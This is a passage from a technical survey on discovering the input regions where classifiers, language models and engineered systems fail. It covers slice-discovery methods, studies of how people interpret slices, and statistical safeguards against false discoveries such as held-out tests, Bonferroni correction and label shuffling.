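*HiBug2* (2025) takes the other approach. The program generates attributes that describe the dataset and measures the classifier's error rate on combinations of them, such as "brown fur and snowy background". Each combination is again a region defined by conditions, so an engineer can collect new photos that meet them. In a small user study, all four participants preferred HiBug2 to its predecessor, but the study did not check whether they drew correct conclusions about the classifier.

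Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, also start from named concepts, but they group the failures instead of searching through conditions. Their method requires a special kind of classifier, a concept bottleneck model. Its first part predicts the probability of each concept, such as "asymmetry" in a photo of a skin lesion, and its second part predicts the class from those probabilities alone. Anyone can overwrite a concept's value and see how the predicted class changes. CB-SLICE takes the misclassified validation images and proceeds as follows:

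1. It sets each concept to absent and then to present, and measures how far the class prediction moves. For each class, it keeps the concepts with the largest average effect.
2. It groups the images by the model's confidence in those concepts. Images in a group should share both the true and the predicted values of the concepts.
3. It overwrites the concepts again to see which ones most affect an image's membership of its group. These become the group's keywords, each marked as present or absent.

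The score in step 1 is

(1 − c) × D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + c × D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where c is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ is the original class prediction, ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions with the concept absent and present, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weights come from the model's own beliefs, which creates a blind spot. If the model is certain that a concept is present, the score is zero even if the concept is absent and correcting it would fix the class.

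Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with known weak spots. The table gives precision-at-10 first, then purity, which is the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the planted one. All three methods analysed the same type of concept bottleneck model.

| Dataset | Planted failures | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
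| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | Outdoor cats, indoor dogs | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| Sums of two digits | 1 + 1 without its usual red colour, rare 2 + 2 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

Precision-at-10 is not enough to judge a slice. In Domino's result on the digits, about four of the ten top-ranked images were correct, but only 2% of the images in the whole slice were.

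CB-SLICE had two advantages in this comparison. It groups only misclassified images, so correct predictions can't dilute its slices. Its concepts also included the planted causes, such as the bird's background and the colour red. The results therefore show how well it works when someone has already thought of the right concept. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse with incomplete or noisy concepts.

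The keywords can help choose a repair. One slice of digit pairs had wrong keywords because the model kept reading a 3 on the right as a 2. More varied examples of handwritten 3s might fix that. In a slice of blond men, the model recognized the concepts correctly but still predicted the wrong sex. Only about 1.5% of the men were blond without a big nose, compared with 22% of the women, so the model needed more examples of such men.

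A slice that contains only failures cannot show how often the model fails on inputs that match the slice's description. For example, the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, although this is one of the planted weak spots.

### What people conclude from a slice

An engineer who looks at a slice has to work out which new images the model will get wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can do this. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos and chose five of those objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They used 60 slices, 12 for each object: four from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four random sets of photos in which the model had missed the object.

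Fifteen students with some knowledge of machine learning looked at 12 slices each, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw the 20 top-ranked photos with the model's errors marked. They described a group of photos on which they thought the model did badly, and selected the photos that matched their description. Three students saw each slice, for 180 guesses in total.

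To check a guess, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find other photos that might fit the description, then chose at most 40 that did. They counted the guess as correct if the model's accuracy on these photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of photos of the same object. They found enough photos to check 136 guesses.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
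| Correct guesses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photos matching the guess, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only the difference in correct guesses between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Participants found the Domino and PlaneSpot slices easier to describe than the random sets, but their guesses about coherent slices were no more likely to be correct. Among the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, almost the same as the 61% for all guesses about slices from the two methods.

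People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one of broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions differed.

The percentages depend on the comparison sample. The model found 58% of all broccoli but 88% of the broccoli in the comparison sample, probably because CLIP tends to pick clear, typical photos. A group with 65% accuracy would therefore count as a weak spot, even though the model does better on it than on broccoli in general. Johnson and colleagues chose this sample because CLIP's bias toward easy photos also affects the photos that match a guess. When they used all photos of the object as the comparison instead, fewer guesses were correct, but their main findings held.

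A slice can be coherent without its description identifying a real weakness, because the slice can leave out most of the matching photos that the model got right. Suppose a model misses the giraffe in 17% of giraffe photos, including 17 of the 100 that also show a zebra. Zebras then have no effect on the error rate. A method that looks for similar photos with many errors could still put those 17 misses and three of the successes into one slice. All 20 photos would match "giraffe with a zebra", and the model would have failed on 85% of them, but it would fail on only 17% of new photos that match the description.

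A search with conditions would avoid this mistake, because the region "zebra present" contains all 100 photos, including the 83 successes, so its lift is 1. *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, a 2024 paper on slicing data by meaning, applies the same principle to text descriptions. Its tool tries to find every example that fits a description, so an engineer can check a guess before acting on it.

Complete slices also help when several descriptions fit the same photos. The 20 photos might also all show dry grass and more than one animal. Each description matches a different set of new photos, and only measuring the error rate on each set can show which description, if any, predicts failure.

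### Weak regions of language models

Language models answer questions on so many subjects that it is hard to tell from an overall score where they fail. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree. A language model names the skill each question tests, and the program groups similar skills, then repeatedly divides the groups into smaller ones. Next, it looks for branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. If a branch has a large enough sub-branch that is not weak, the program searches further down, so that it reports a weakness in "abstract algebra" rather than "algebra".

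In a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, correctly answered 75.1% of those on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry. The program builds the tree without using information about which answers were wrong, so each branch includes successes as well as failures. This avoids the zebra problem, provided the skill descriptions are accurate. Zeng and colleagues also trained another model on new problems aimed at its weak branches. Its accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as it did when the new problems were aimed at mathematics in general.

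A low ranking on a branch can reflect voters' preferences rather than a weakness in the model. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a branch about sensitive communication. Many of the requests there were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, generate new questions instead of relying on a fixed benchmark. Their program either looks for unfamiliar topics or varies a question it has already tried. Within each kind of search, it continues from the question with the highest value of

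share of failures so far + β × √(ln(tries for its parent) / tries for this question).

The second term is larger for questions that the program has rarely followed up. If β is 0.5 and the parent has had 23 tries, a question with 8 failures in 20 tries scores 0.60 and one with 1 failure in 3 tries scores 0.84, so the program explores the second question next.

ProbeLLM then groups the failures and asks a language model to describe each group. To keep the descriptions from becoming too broad, it includes similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 19 groups with an average of 12.6 failures each, compared with four groups of about 60 from existing benchmarks. However, 37% of the failures fit no group. ProbeLLM also deliberately searches for hard questions, so its error rates do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

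Similarity to earlier failures can also help testers choose what to test. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, write new questions from Wikipedia paragraphs that resemble those a model has already got wrong. Eight models got an average of 38% of these questions wrong, compared with 30% for an earlier method that used the same number of questions.

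Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, study failures that occur only occasionally because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt 1% of the time, five tries have about a 5% chance of producing one, and 150 tries have a 78% chance. Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so they trained a classifier on the results of five tries per prompt and used it to choose which apparently safe prompts to test further.

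With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 of 5,694 prompts produced no unsafe answer in five tries, but 16.0% of those 4,923 produced at least one in 150 tries. Among the tenth that the classifier ranked riskiest, the share was 40.8%, which is 2.54 times the overall share (its lift). With Gemma 3n E4B, the lift was 1.87. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed gave lifts of 2.40 and 1.68, so most of the benefit did not require a trained classifier. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and in a check of 200, a human agreed with 81% of its unsafe labels. Some prompts with only one or two unsafe answers in 150 may therefore have had none.

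Labeling by people can take most of the effort when the aim is to find every member of a slice. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to select online comments for a person to label as inside or outside a slice. The program selects the comments it classifies with the least confidence, then retrains on the new labels. For a slice based on readers' disagreement with a comment, it reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. That result required careful tuning of a neural network, and a simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. Slices about women or Christians were easier to learn, probably because the comments share certain words.

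As with rare failures, high accuracy is weak evidence that a program has learned the slice if only a few of the comments belong to it. The experiment also used slices that people had already defined, so it measured how few resources a program needs to learn a known slice and did not test whether it could discover a new one.

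## Why a discovered region can be false or a failure missed

A subgroup search returns its best region even when the failures follow no pattern. Suppose 120 failures fall at random among 1,000 samples. Four samples chosen beforehand would all be failures with a probability of

(120 × 119 × 118 × 117) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) ≈ 0.0002,

or about 200 in a million. The earlier search with ten features and ten bins per feature had about 19 million boxes to choose from. If the samples lie at random over the input space, roughly 390,000 of those boxes contain exactly four of them, so about 80 boxes will contain four failures and no passing samples. All 80 have a precision of 1 and the highest possible lift.

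A search can also miss real failures because no sample fell among them or no box fits them. In this section, "failure" means an unacceptable response of the system, except where a surrogate supplies the labels.

### Why an ordinary p-value misleads

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the region had no connection with the failures. For a box with four failures out of four, it is 0.0002, far below the usual limit of 0.05. That figure is correct for a box that an engineer chose before seeing the results. But the search used the results to choose this box from 19 million, and the probability that at least one of those boxes would have a p-value this low by chance alone is practically 1.

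Webb (2007) demonstrated the problem in *Discovering Significant Patterns* on 100 tables of pure noise, each with 10,000 rows and 100 yes/no columns. The program looked for rules that predict one column from up to four others. It returned the maximum of 1,000 rules for every table, even when each rule had to pass a significance test at the 0.05 level. In the most extreme rule, the predicted value occurred in 61.8% of the matching rows, although the true share was 50%. No rules remained after either of the two corrections described in the next two parts.

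Selecting the region with the highest observed failure rate also makes its failure rate look higher than it is. If 1,000 unrelated regions each have 25 samples and a true failure rate of 20%, the average region will have five failures, but the region with the most will typically have 12, an apparent rate of 48%. Another 25 samples from that region would contain about five failures. The overestimate is largest for small regions, because their observed rates vary most. This is one reason the regions in Bach's experiments scored lower on new samples than on the samples used to find them.

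### Fresh or held-out samples

The most direct remedy is to record the region's bounds and then run the system again at points spread evenly within them. All eight samples in region C of the earlier table failed. If C were no worse than the rest of the input space, each new run would fail with a probability of 0.12, and ten runs would produce five or more failures only 0.4% of the time. The new runs also give an unbiased estimate of the region's failure rate, because they were not used to choose the region.

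When more runs are too expensive, the engineer can hold back part of the table. Webb's version works like this:

1. Split the samples at random into two halves.
2. Search the first half and make a short list of regions with exact bounds.
3. Count the failures in each listed region in the second half, and calculate a p-value from those counts alone.
4. Divide 0.05 by the number of regions on the list, and keep the regions whose p-values do not exceed the result.

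With ten regions on the list, the limit is 0.005. The 19 million boxes available in the first half don't change this limit, because only ten of them were tested.

The drawback of splitting the data is that each step has only half of it. Region C would have about four samples in each half. If it were selected for testing on the second half, its four failures would have a p-value of about 0.0002 and it would pass. But it might not be selected, because random failures would produce more than a hundred boxes in the first half that look just as good. Similarly, in Webb's experiments with planted patterns, the held-out test rejected few of the real patterns. Most of the real patterns that were missed had never been among the candidates tested.

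### Correcting for the number of candidates

The engineer can instead keep all the samples together and make the limit stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of candidates or, equivalently, multiplies each p-value by that number. Region C's p-value of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.66 when multiplied by 19 million, so C does not pass. Region A, with 42 failures among 60 samples, has a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. It would pass even if every value in the table could be a cut point, which gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ boxes.

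The number of candidates has to include every box the search could have selected. Webb criticizes an earlier program for counting only the patterns that survived its other filters, since those filters had already favored patterns likely to pass the significance test.

A deeper search therefore makes every region harder to confirm. If the engineer had decided beforehand to allow only two features per box, there would have been 131,760 candidates, and a two-feature region with C's counts would have passed with a corrected p-value of 0.005. Webb saw the same effect with planted rules that had only one condition each. When the program also searched for rules with more conditions, it found fewer of the planted ones.

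*Layered Critical Values* (Webb, 2008) reduces this loss by setting different limits for different parts of the search. For example, an engineer could reserve half of the 0.05 for boxes with one or two features and the other half for boxes with three. The two-feature region would still pass, and the search could still look for three-feature regions.

Bonferroni is often too strict because it counts overlapping boxes as separate chances for an error. It also ignores how unlikely most boxes are to produce the result. Of the 19 million boxes, only about 390,000 contain exactly eight samples, and boxes with more samples have almost no chance of containing only failures. Adding up the chances for all boxes with eight or more samples shows that random failures would produce an all-failing one in at most about 1.5% of tables, which makes C fairly good evidence.

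### Shuffling the labels and searching again

That 1.5% came from a calculation for one simple case. Shuffling gives a similar answer for any search:

1. Leave the features in place and shuffle the pass/fail column. This breaks any connection between the two but keeps the number of failures.
2. Run the whole search again with the same settings and record the best score.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
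4. Count the shuffled searches that scored at least as high as the real one. If b of m did, the p-value is (b + 1) / (m + 1).

Each search on shuffled data is as able as the real search to find a box that scores well by chance, so the number of candidates needs no separate correction.

The result depends on the score. With precision and a minimum of eight samples, region C would probably pass. With WRAcc it would almost certainly fail, because it has only 7 more failures than the base rate predicts. In a shuffled table, this surplus has a standard deviation of about 5 for a single box that covers half the samples, and the best of millions of boxes will have a much larger surplus. A shuffled table would be very unlikely to match region B's surplus of 42. The engineer therefore has to choose the score before looking at the results, because choosing it afterwards would be another hidden search.

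*Exceptional Model Mining* (Duivesteijn, 2013) applied the method, which Duivesteijn and Knobbe first published in 2011, to the 1,000 regions with the highest WRAcc in each of 20 datasets. Every region passed at the 0.05 level in five datasets, but 45% passed in a table of tic-tac-toe positions and only 7% in a 24-row table about contact lenses. Of the 12 scores compared, the chi-squared statistic best separated the top regions from shuffled results. Precision did significantly worse when the comparison covered the top 100 regions.

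Duivesteijn calculates p-values from a normal curve fitted to the shuffled scores, rather than by counting how many of them match or beat the region's score. The curve makes it possible to compare regions that beat every shuffled score, but its justification is weak because the central limit theorem applies to the average of many scores, and the test compares one region with individual best scores, which are often skewed. Counting is safer, although 1,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.001.

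The main drawback of shuffling the labels is the time it takes. Repeating a 13-second beam search a thousand times takes about three and a half hours, and repeating Bach's solver search as often would take nearly 13 days. Liu, Zhang and Wong, in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, save time by listing the candidate regions only once, since shuffling the labels does not change which samples lie in a region. They also store p-values for reuse, which made the calculation about ten times faster on almost all their datasets. Shuffling could still take tens of times as long as a Bonferroni correction. The single listing works for an exhaustive search over fixed bins but not for beam search, where the labels determine which boxes the program visits. *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns* (2024) describes FSR, an algorithm that strictly limits the risk of false discoveries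 using only a small number of tables with random labels.

### Which remedy finds more real regions

Liu and colleagues compared all three remedies on tables with one planted rule. Each table had 2,000 rows in two equally large classes, and the rule covered 400 rows. When 60% of those rows belonged to the rule's class, shuffling found the rule in almost all of the 100 tables, the Bonferroni correction found it in 44, and held-out data found it in fewer. Every method found the rule at 70%, and none did at 55%.

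Halving the data greatly weakens the evidence for a rule like this. The p-value rises from about 0.000008 when 240 of 400 rows are in the right class to about 0.0016 when 120 of 200 are.

On ten real datasets, however, Webb's held-out test accepted the most rules in seven cases, and the Bonferroni correction did in three. The held-out test did better as the search space grew, because the Bonferroni limit became extremely small. Nobody knows which rules were real, and Webb did not include shuffling in the comparison.

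Shuffling looks like the best choice for an engineer with a few hundred samples and a fast search. With a very large table, losing half the samples matters less, and held-out data is simpler. If the engineer can do ten fresh runs, they are better than either method because they test the system itself and use up none of the original samples.

All of these limits keep the chance of even one false region below 5%, which may be unnecessarily strict when engineers plan to check every region. Liu and colleagues also tested procedures that instead limit the expected share of false results, so that about one reported region in twenty may be false.

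### A significant region can still be a poor description

A box can pass the significance tests even if its bounds are wrong, because the tests reject only the hypothesis that the box is unrelated to the failures. For example, suppose a box contains 50 of region A's 60 samples, 35 of them failures, along with 50 samples from elsewhere that all passed. Its precision is 0.35 and its p-value is about 10⁻¹⁰, so it survives the correction for 19 million boxes, even though half of its samples have nothing to do with the failures.

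A region with a real effect can also make other regions look significant, because shuffling assumes that no region matters. When 70% of the rows covered by a planted rule belonged to the rule's class, Liu and colleagues found that shuffling reported at least one false rule in about half of the tables, instead of the intended 5%. They suggest that planting a strong rule also changed the class balance in the remaining rows.

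van Leeuwen and Ukkonen, in *Expect the Unexpected*, show how low this bar can be. In a housing dataset with 506 rows, they considered regions with up to three conditions and at least 5% of the rows. The average target value was at least one standard deviation above the overall average in about 6% of these regions, but in only about one in eight million random subsets of similar sizes. A smooth trend is enough to cause this. If a voltage rises steadily with temperature, almost any sizeable hot region will differ significantly from a random subset. They conclude that such tests remove obvious false discoveries but leave many regions that are not especially informative.

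A region may also include a condition unrelated to failure. Suppose region B's 200 samples include 100 with low humidity, and 40 of those fail. Adding "low humidity" raises the precision from 0.33 to 0.40. This difference has a p-value of about 0.03, and with hundreds of possible conditions to add, several will produce a difference this large by chance. Webb therefore requires a rule to be significantly better than each version with one condition left out. In *Discovering Significant Patterns under Sequential False Discovery Control*, Dalleiger and Vreeken update their expectations after finding each significant pattern, so the next one has to add something new.

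### How much the results shift

A real region can still move when the samples change, as PRIM's boxes did in Arzamasov and Böhm's experiments.

Varga (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling on Subgroup Discovery in Configuration Spaces*, tested this on eight configurable programs, including a database and a video encoder. Varga had measurements for every configuration of each program, so the regions found in the full data could serve as a reference. Varga then drew samples of 1% to 50% with different random seeds and searched those. With random samples of 20%, the typical region contained every sampled member of its reference region in seven of the eight programs. It was less good at excluding other configurations, and results varied widely between samples. Larger samples improved the results only slightly.

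The 20% figure came to 204 configurations for the smallest program and 43,200 for the largest, so it is not a general rule. It also can't be applied to a system with continuous inputs, which has infinitely many possible configurations.

Regions found from very small samples could appear more precise than they were. For the two smallest programs, a 1% sample had only 10 or 11 configurations, yet the regions found from it appeared more precise than those from 5% or 10% samples. Varga attributes this to a few configurations falling into the right region by luck.

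Results also depended on how samples were chosen. Spreading them out by distance made results more consistent, but on the compression program 7z it lowered the median overlap score from 1.0 to 0.4. Two deterministic methods, one based on a solver and one on covering combinations of options, often recovered one reference region well but missed the others.

An engineer with only one table can imitate new samples by drawing 1,000 rows from it with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeating the search. After 100 repetitions, the spread of the region's bounds shows how precisely the data determine them. If the lower temperature limit varies between 72 and 76 degrees, it is fairly reliable, but if it varies between 50 and 85, it is too uncertain to base a design rule on. Comparing the samples in each region is better than comparing the regions' descriptions, because two correlated features can replace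 each other in a description without changing the region much.

However, bootstrapping cannot show that a region is real, because a cluster of failures that arose by chance in the original table persists in tables resampled from it. On average, about five of the eight failures in region C would reappear in a bootstrap table, some more than once, and C would have a precision of 1 practically every time.

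A separate check is to repeat the search with slightly different bins, scores or failure thresholds, since a real region is more likely than a false one to reappear.

### Failures where nobody sampled

Suppose 300 random runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For n runs, the bound is

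1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

This bound applies to the input space as a whole, weighted by where the runs took place. The corner where temperature, voltage and load are all in the top tenth of their ranges fills 0.1% of the space, so there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 runs landed there. If the system fails at every setting in that corner and nowhere else, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, which is within the 1% bound. With no runs in the corner, the failure rate there could be anything from 0 to 100%.

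A 1% bound for the corner alone would take 300 passing runs inside it. Randomly sampling the whole space would take about 300,000 runs to get that many in the corner. Engineers who worry about a particular corner should therefore sample it deliberately.

When failures are rare, the difficulty is usually finding any. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 random runs to get three failures. If those three were the only samples in some box, the p-value would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is low enough to remain significant after correcting for 19 million boxes. A search limited to the first 300 runs would probably have no failures to use.

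### Failures that boxes describe badly

A box may fit a failure region poorly even with plenty of samples. Suppose a part fails when the sum of two inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, exceeds 1.6, so that the failing settings form a triangle in one corner. The largest box inside that triangle covers half of it, and the smallest box around it has a precision of one half.

With three inputs and a failing corner cut off in the same way, the largest box inside it covers only 22% of the failures, and the smallest box around it has a precision of 17%. A search will return a compromise between the two, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that an unknown factor decides which samples in the box fail.

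Adding a new feature can solve this problem. In the amplifier, with the other four inputs fixed as before, the single condition "Rb2 / Rb1 above 0.69" describes the failures almost exactly. An engineer who knows the physics can add such a ratio to the table before the search. Arzamasov and Böhm mention a variant of PRIM that finds slanted boundaries itself. It uses principal component analysis to build new features from weighted sums of the old ones, but the resulting conditions are harder to interpret. A union of several boxes can also approximate a slanted or curved boundary.

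A region can also fit poorly because a relevant feature is missing from the data. Suppose the part fails whenever the temperature is above 80 degrees and the supply voltage is low, but nobody recorded the voltage, which was low in a fifth of the runs. The best region is then "temperature above 80", with a precision of 20%. No search method can find a better region, and more samples won't raise the precision. Running the same recorded settings several times can help reveal the problem. If the results differ, either the system is random or something unrecorded affects it.

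A shallow search has a similar effect, but the data needed to correct it are available. If a part fails only when three inputs are all in their top fifth, the best region with two conditions also has a precision of 20%. Yang and colleagues prove that, when region size is not limited, a region with the greatest possible deviation must be uniform inside. When failures cluster in one area of a region, the engineer should therefore search that region again with another condition, then test the narrower region on fresh samples.

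### When the surrogate supplies the labels

A surrogate can label thousands of new settings, but its errors become part of the target. Suppose a surrogate labels 10,000 settings as follows.

| Group of settings | Settings | Real failures | Labelled as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure region | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Hot corner | 200 | 0 | 196 |
| Low-voltage edge | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Everywhere else | 9,600 | 0 | 0 |

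The surrogate is correct on 97.8% of the settings, but the search ranks the hot corner first, even though the system never fails there. The hot corner has a weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc) of 0.0188, compared with 0.0173 for the known failure region. The search also cannot detect the real failures at the low-voltage edge.

None of the statistical tests would show that the hot corner is false, because the surrogate does predict failures there. Shuffled labels would almost never produce such a strong region, and held-out settings labelled by the same surrogate would confirm it. A solver would also confirm it, since its proofs concern only the surrogate. Ten times as many labelled points would make the evidence for the false region look even stronger, because extra labels do not correct the surrogate's errors.

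Ten real runs in the hot corner would be enough to test the 98% failure rate estimated from the labels. If all ten pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate there is only 26%. The exact formula is needed for so few runs, because the approximation 3/n would give 30%. The missed edge is harder to find because the labels contain no sign of it. It fills 0.2% of the settings, so even 500 real runs at random settings would have a 37% chance of missing it completely.

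### A marker or a cause

A region can be real, stable and based on measurements, and still not show why the system fails. In the earlier example, a fan speeds up as the temperature rises. If the part fails because it overheats, the region "fan speed above 3,000" will contain most of the failures. The region is useful for predicting them, but slowing the fan would not prevent them and would probably make the overheating worse.

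How engineers collected the data affects how serious this problem is. A Latin hypercube design rarely produces strongly correlated inputs, but features in logs from normal operation often change together. They may also share a cause that nobody recorded, or one may be a consequence of the failure, as many of the competing explanations in Intel's data were.

To find out which feature matters, the engineer changes one and holds the others fixed. In this case a climate chamber can hold the part's temperature constant while the fan speed changes. Suppose 20 runs at each combination give these failures:

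| | Slow fan | Fast fan |
|---|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 90 degrees | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Raising the temperature causes failures at both fan speeds, while changing the fan speed makes almost no difference at either temperature. With the fast fan, a difference as large as 12 failures against none would arise by chance about once in 44,000 experiments. The engineer planned this comparison in advance, so it needs no correction for millions of candidates.

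Running all four combinations of temperature and fan speed is important. If failures required both heat and a fast fan, changing either would stop them, and an engineer who changed only the fan speed might think the temperature was harmless. If either were enough to cause failures, changing one at a time from a hot setting with a fast fan would stop none of them, and both would look harmless.

The order of the runs should be random. If all the cool runs were in the morning and all the hot runs in the afternoon, a drifting power supply could produce the same results. Holding the other features fixed also limits the conclusion to those values. Repeating the comparison at a few other supply voltages would show whether the effect of temperature is more general.

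Engineers can run this test easily in a simulator, where they can set every input. It is harder when the region consists of events in a log, because nobody can directly set an event such as "the clock never switched off". They then have to change something that leads to the event, for example by forcing a signal or changing the design, and see whether the failures stop. Changing the surrogate's inputs is no substitute, because the surrogate may not have learned the separate effect of each input. If heat and fan speed always rose together in its training logs, for example, its predictions for a hot part with a slow fan are guesses.
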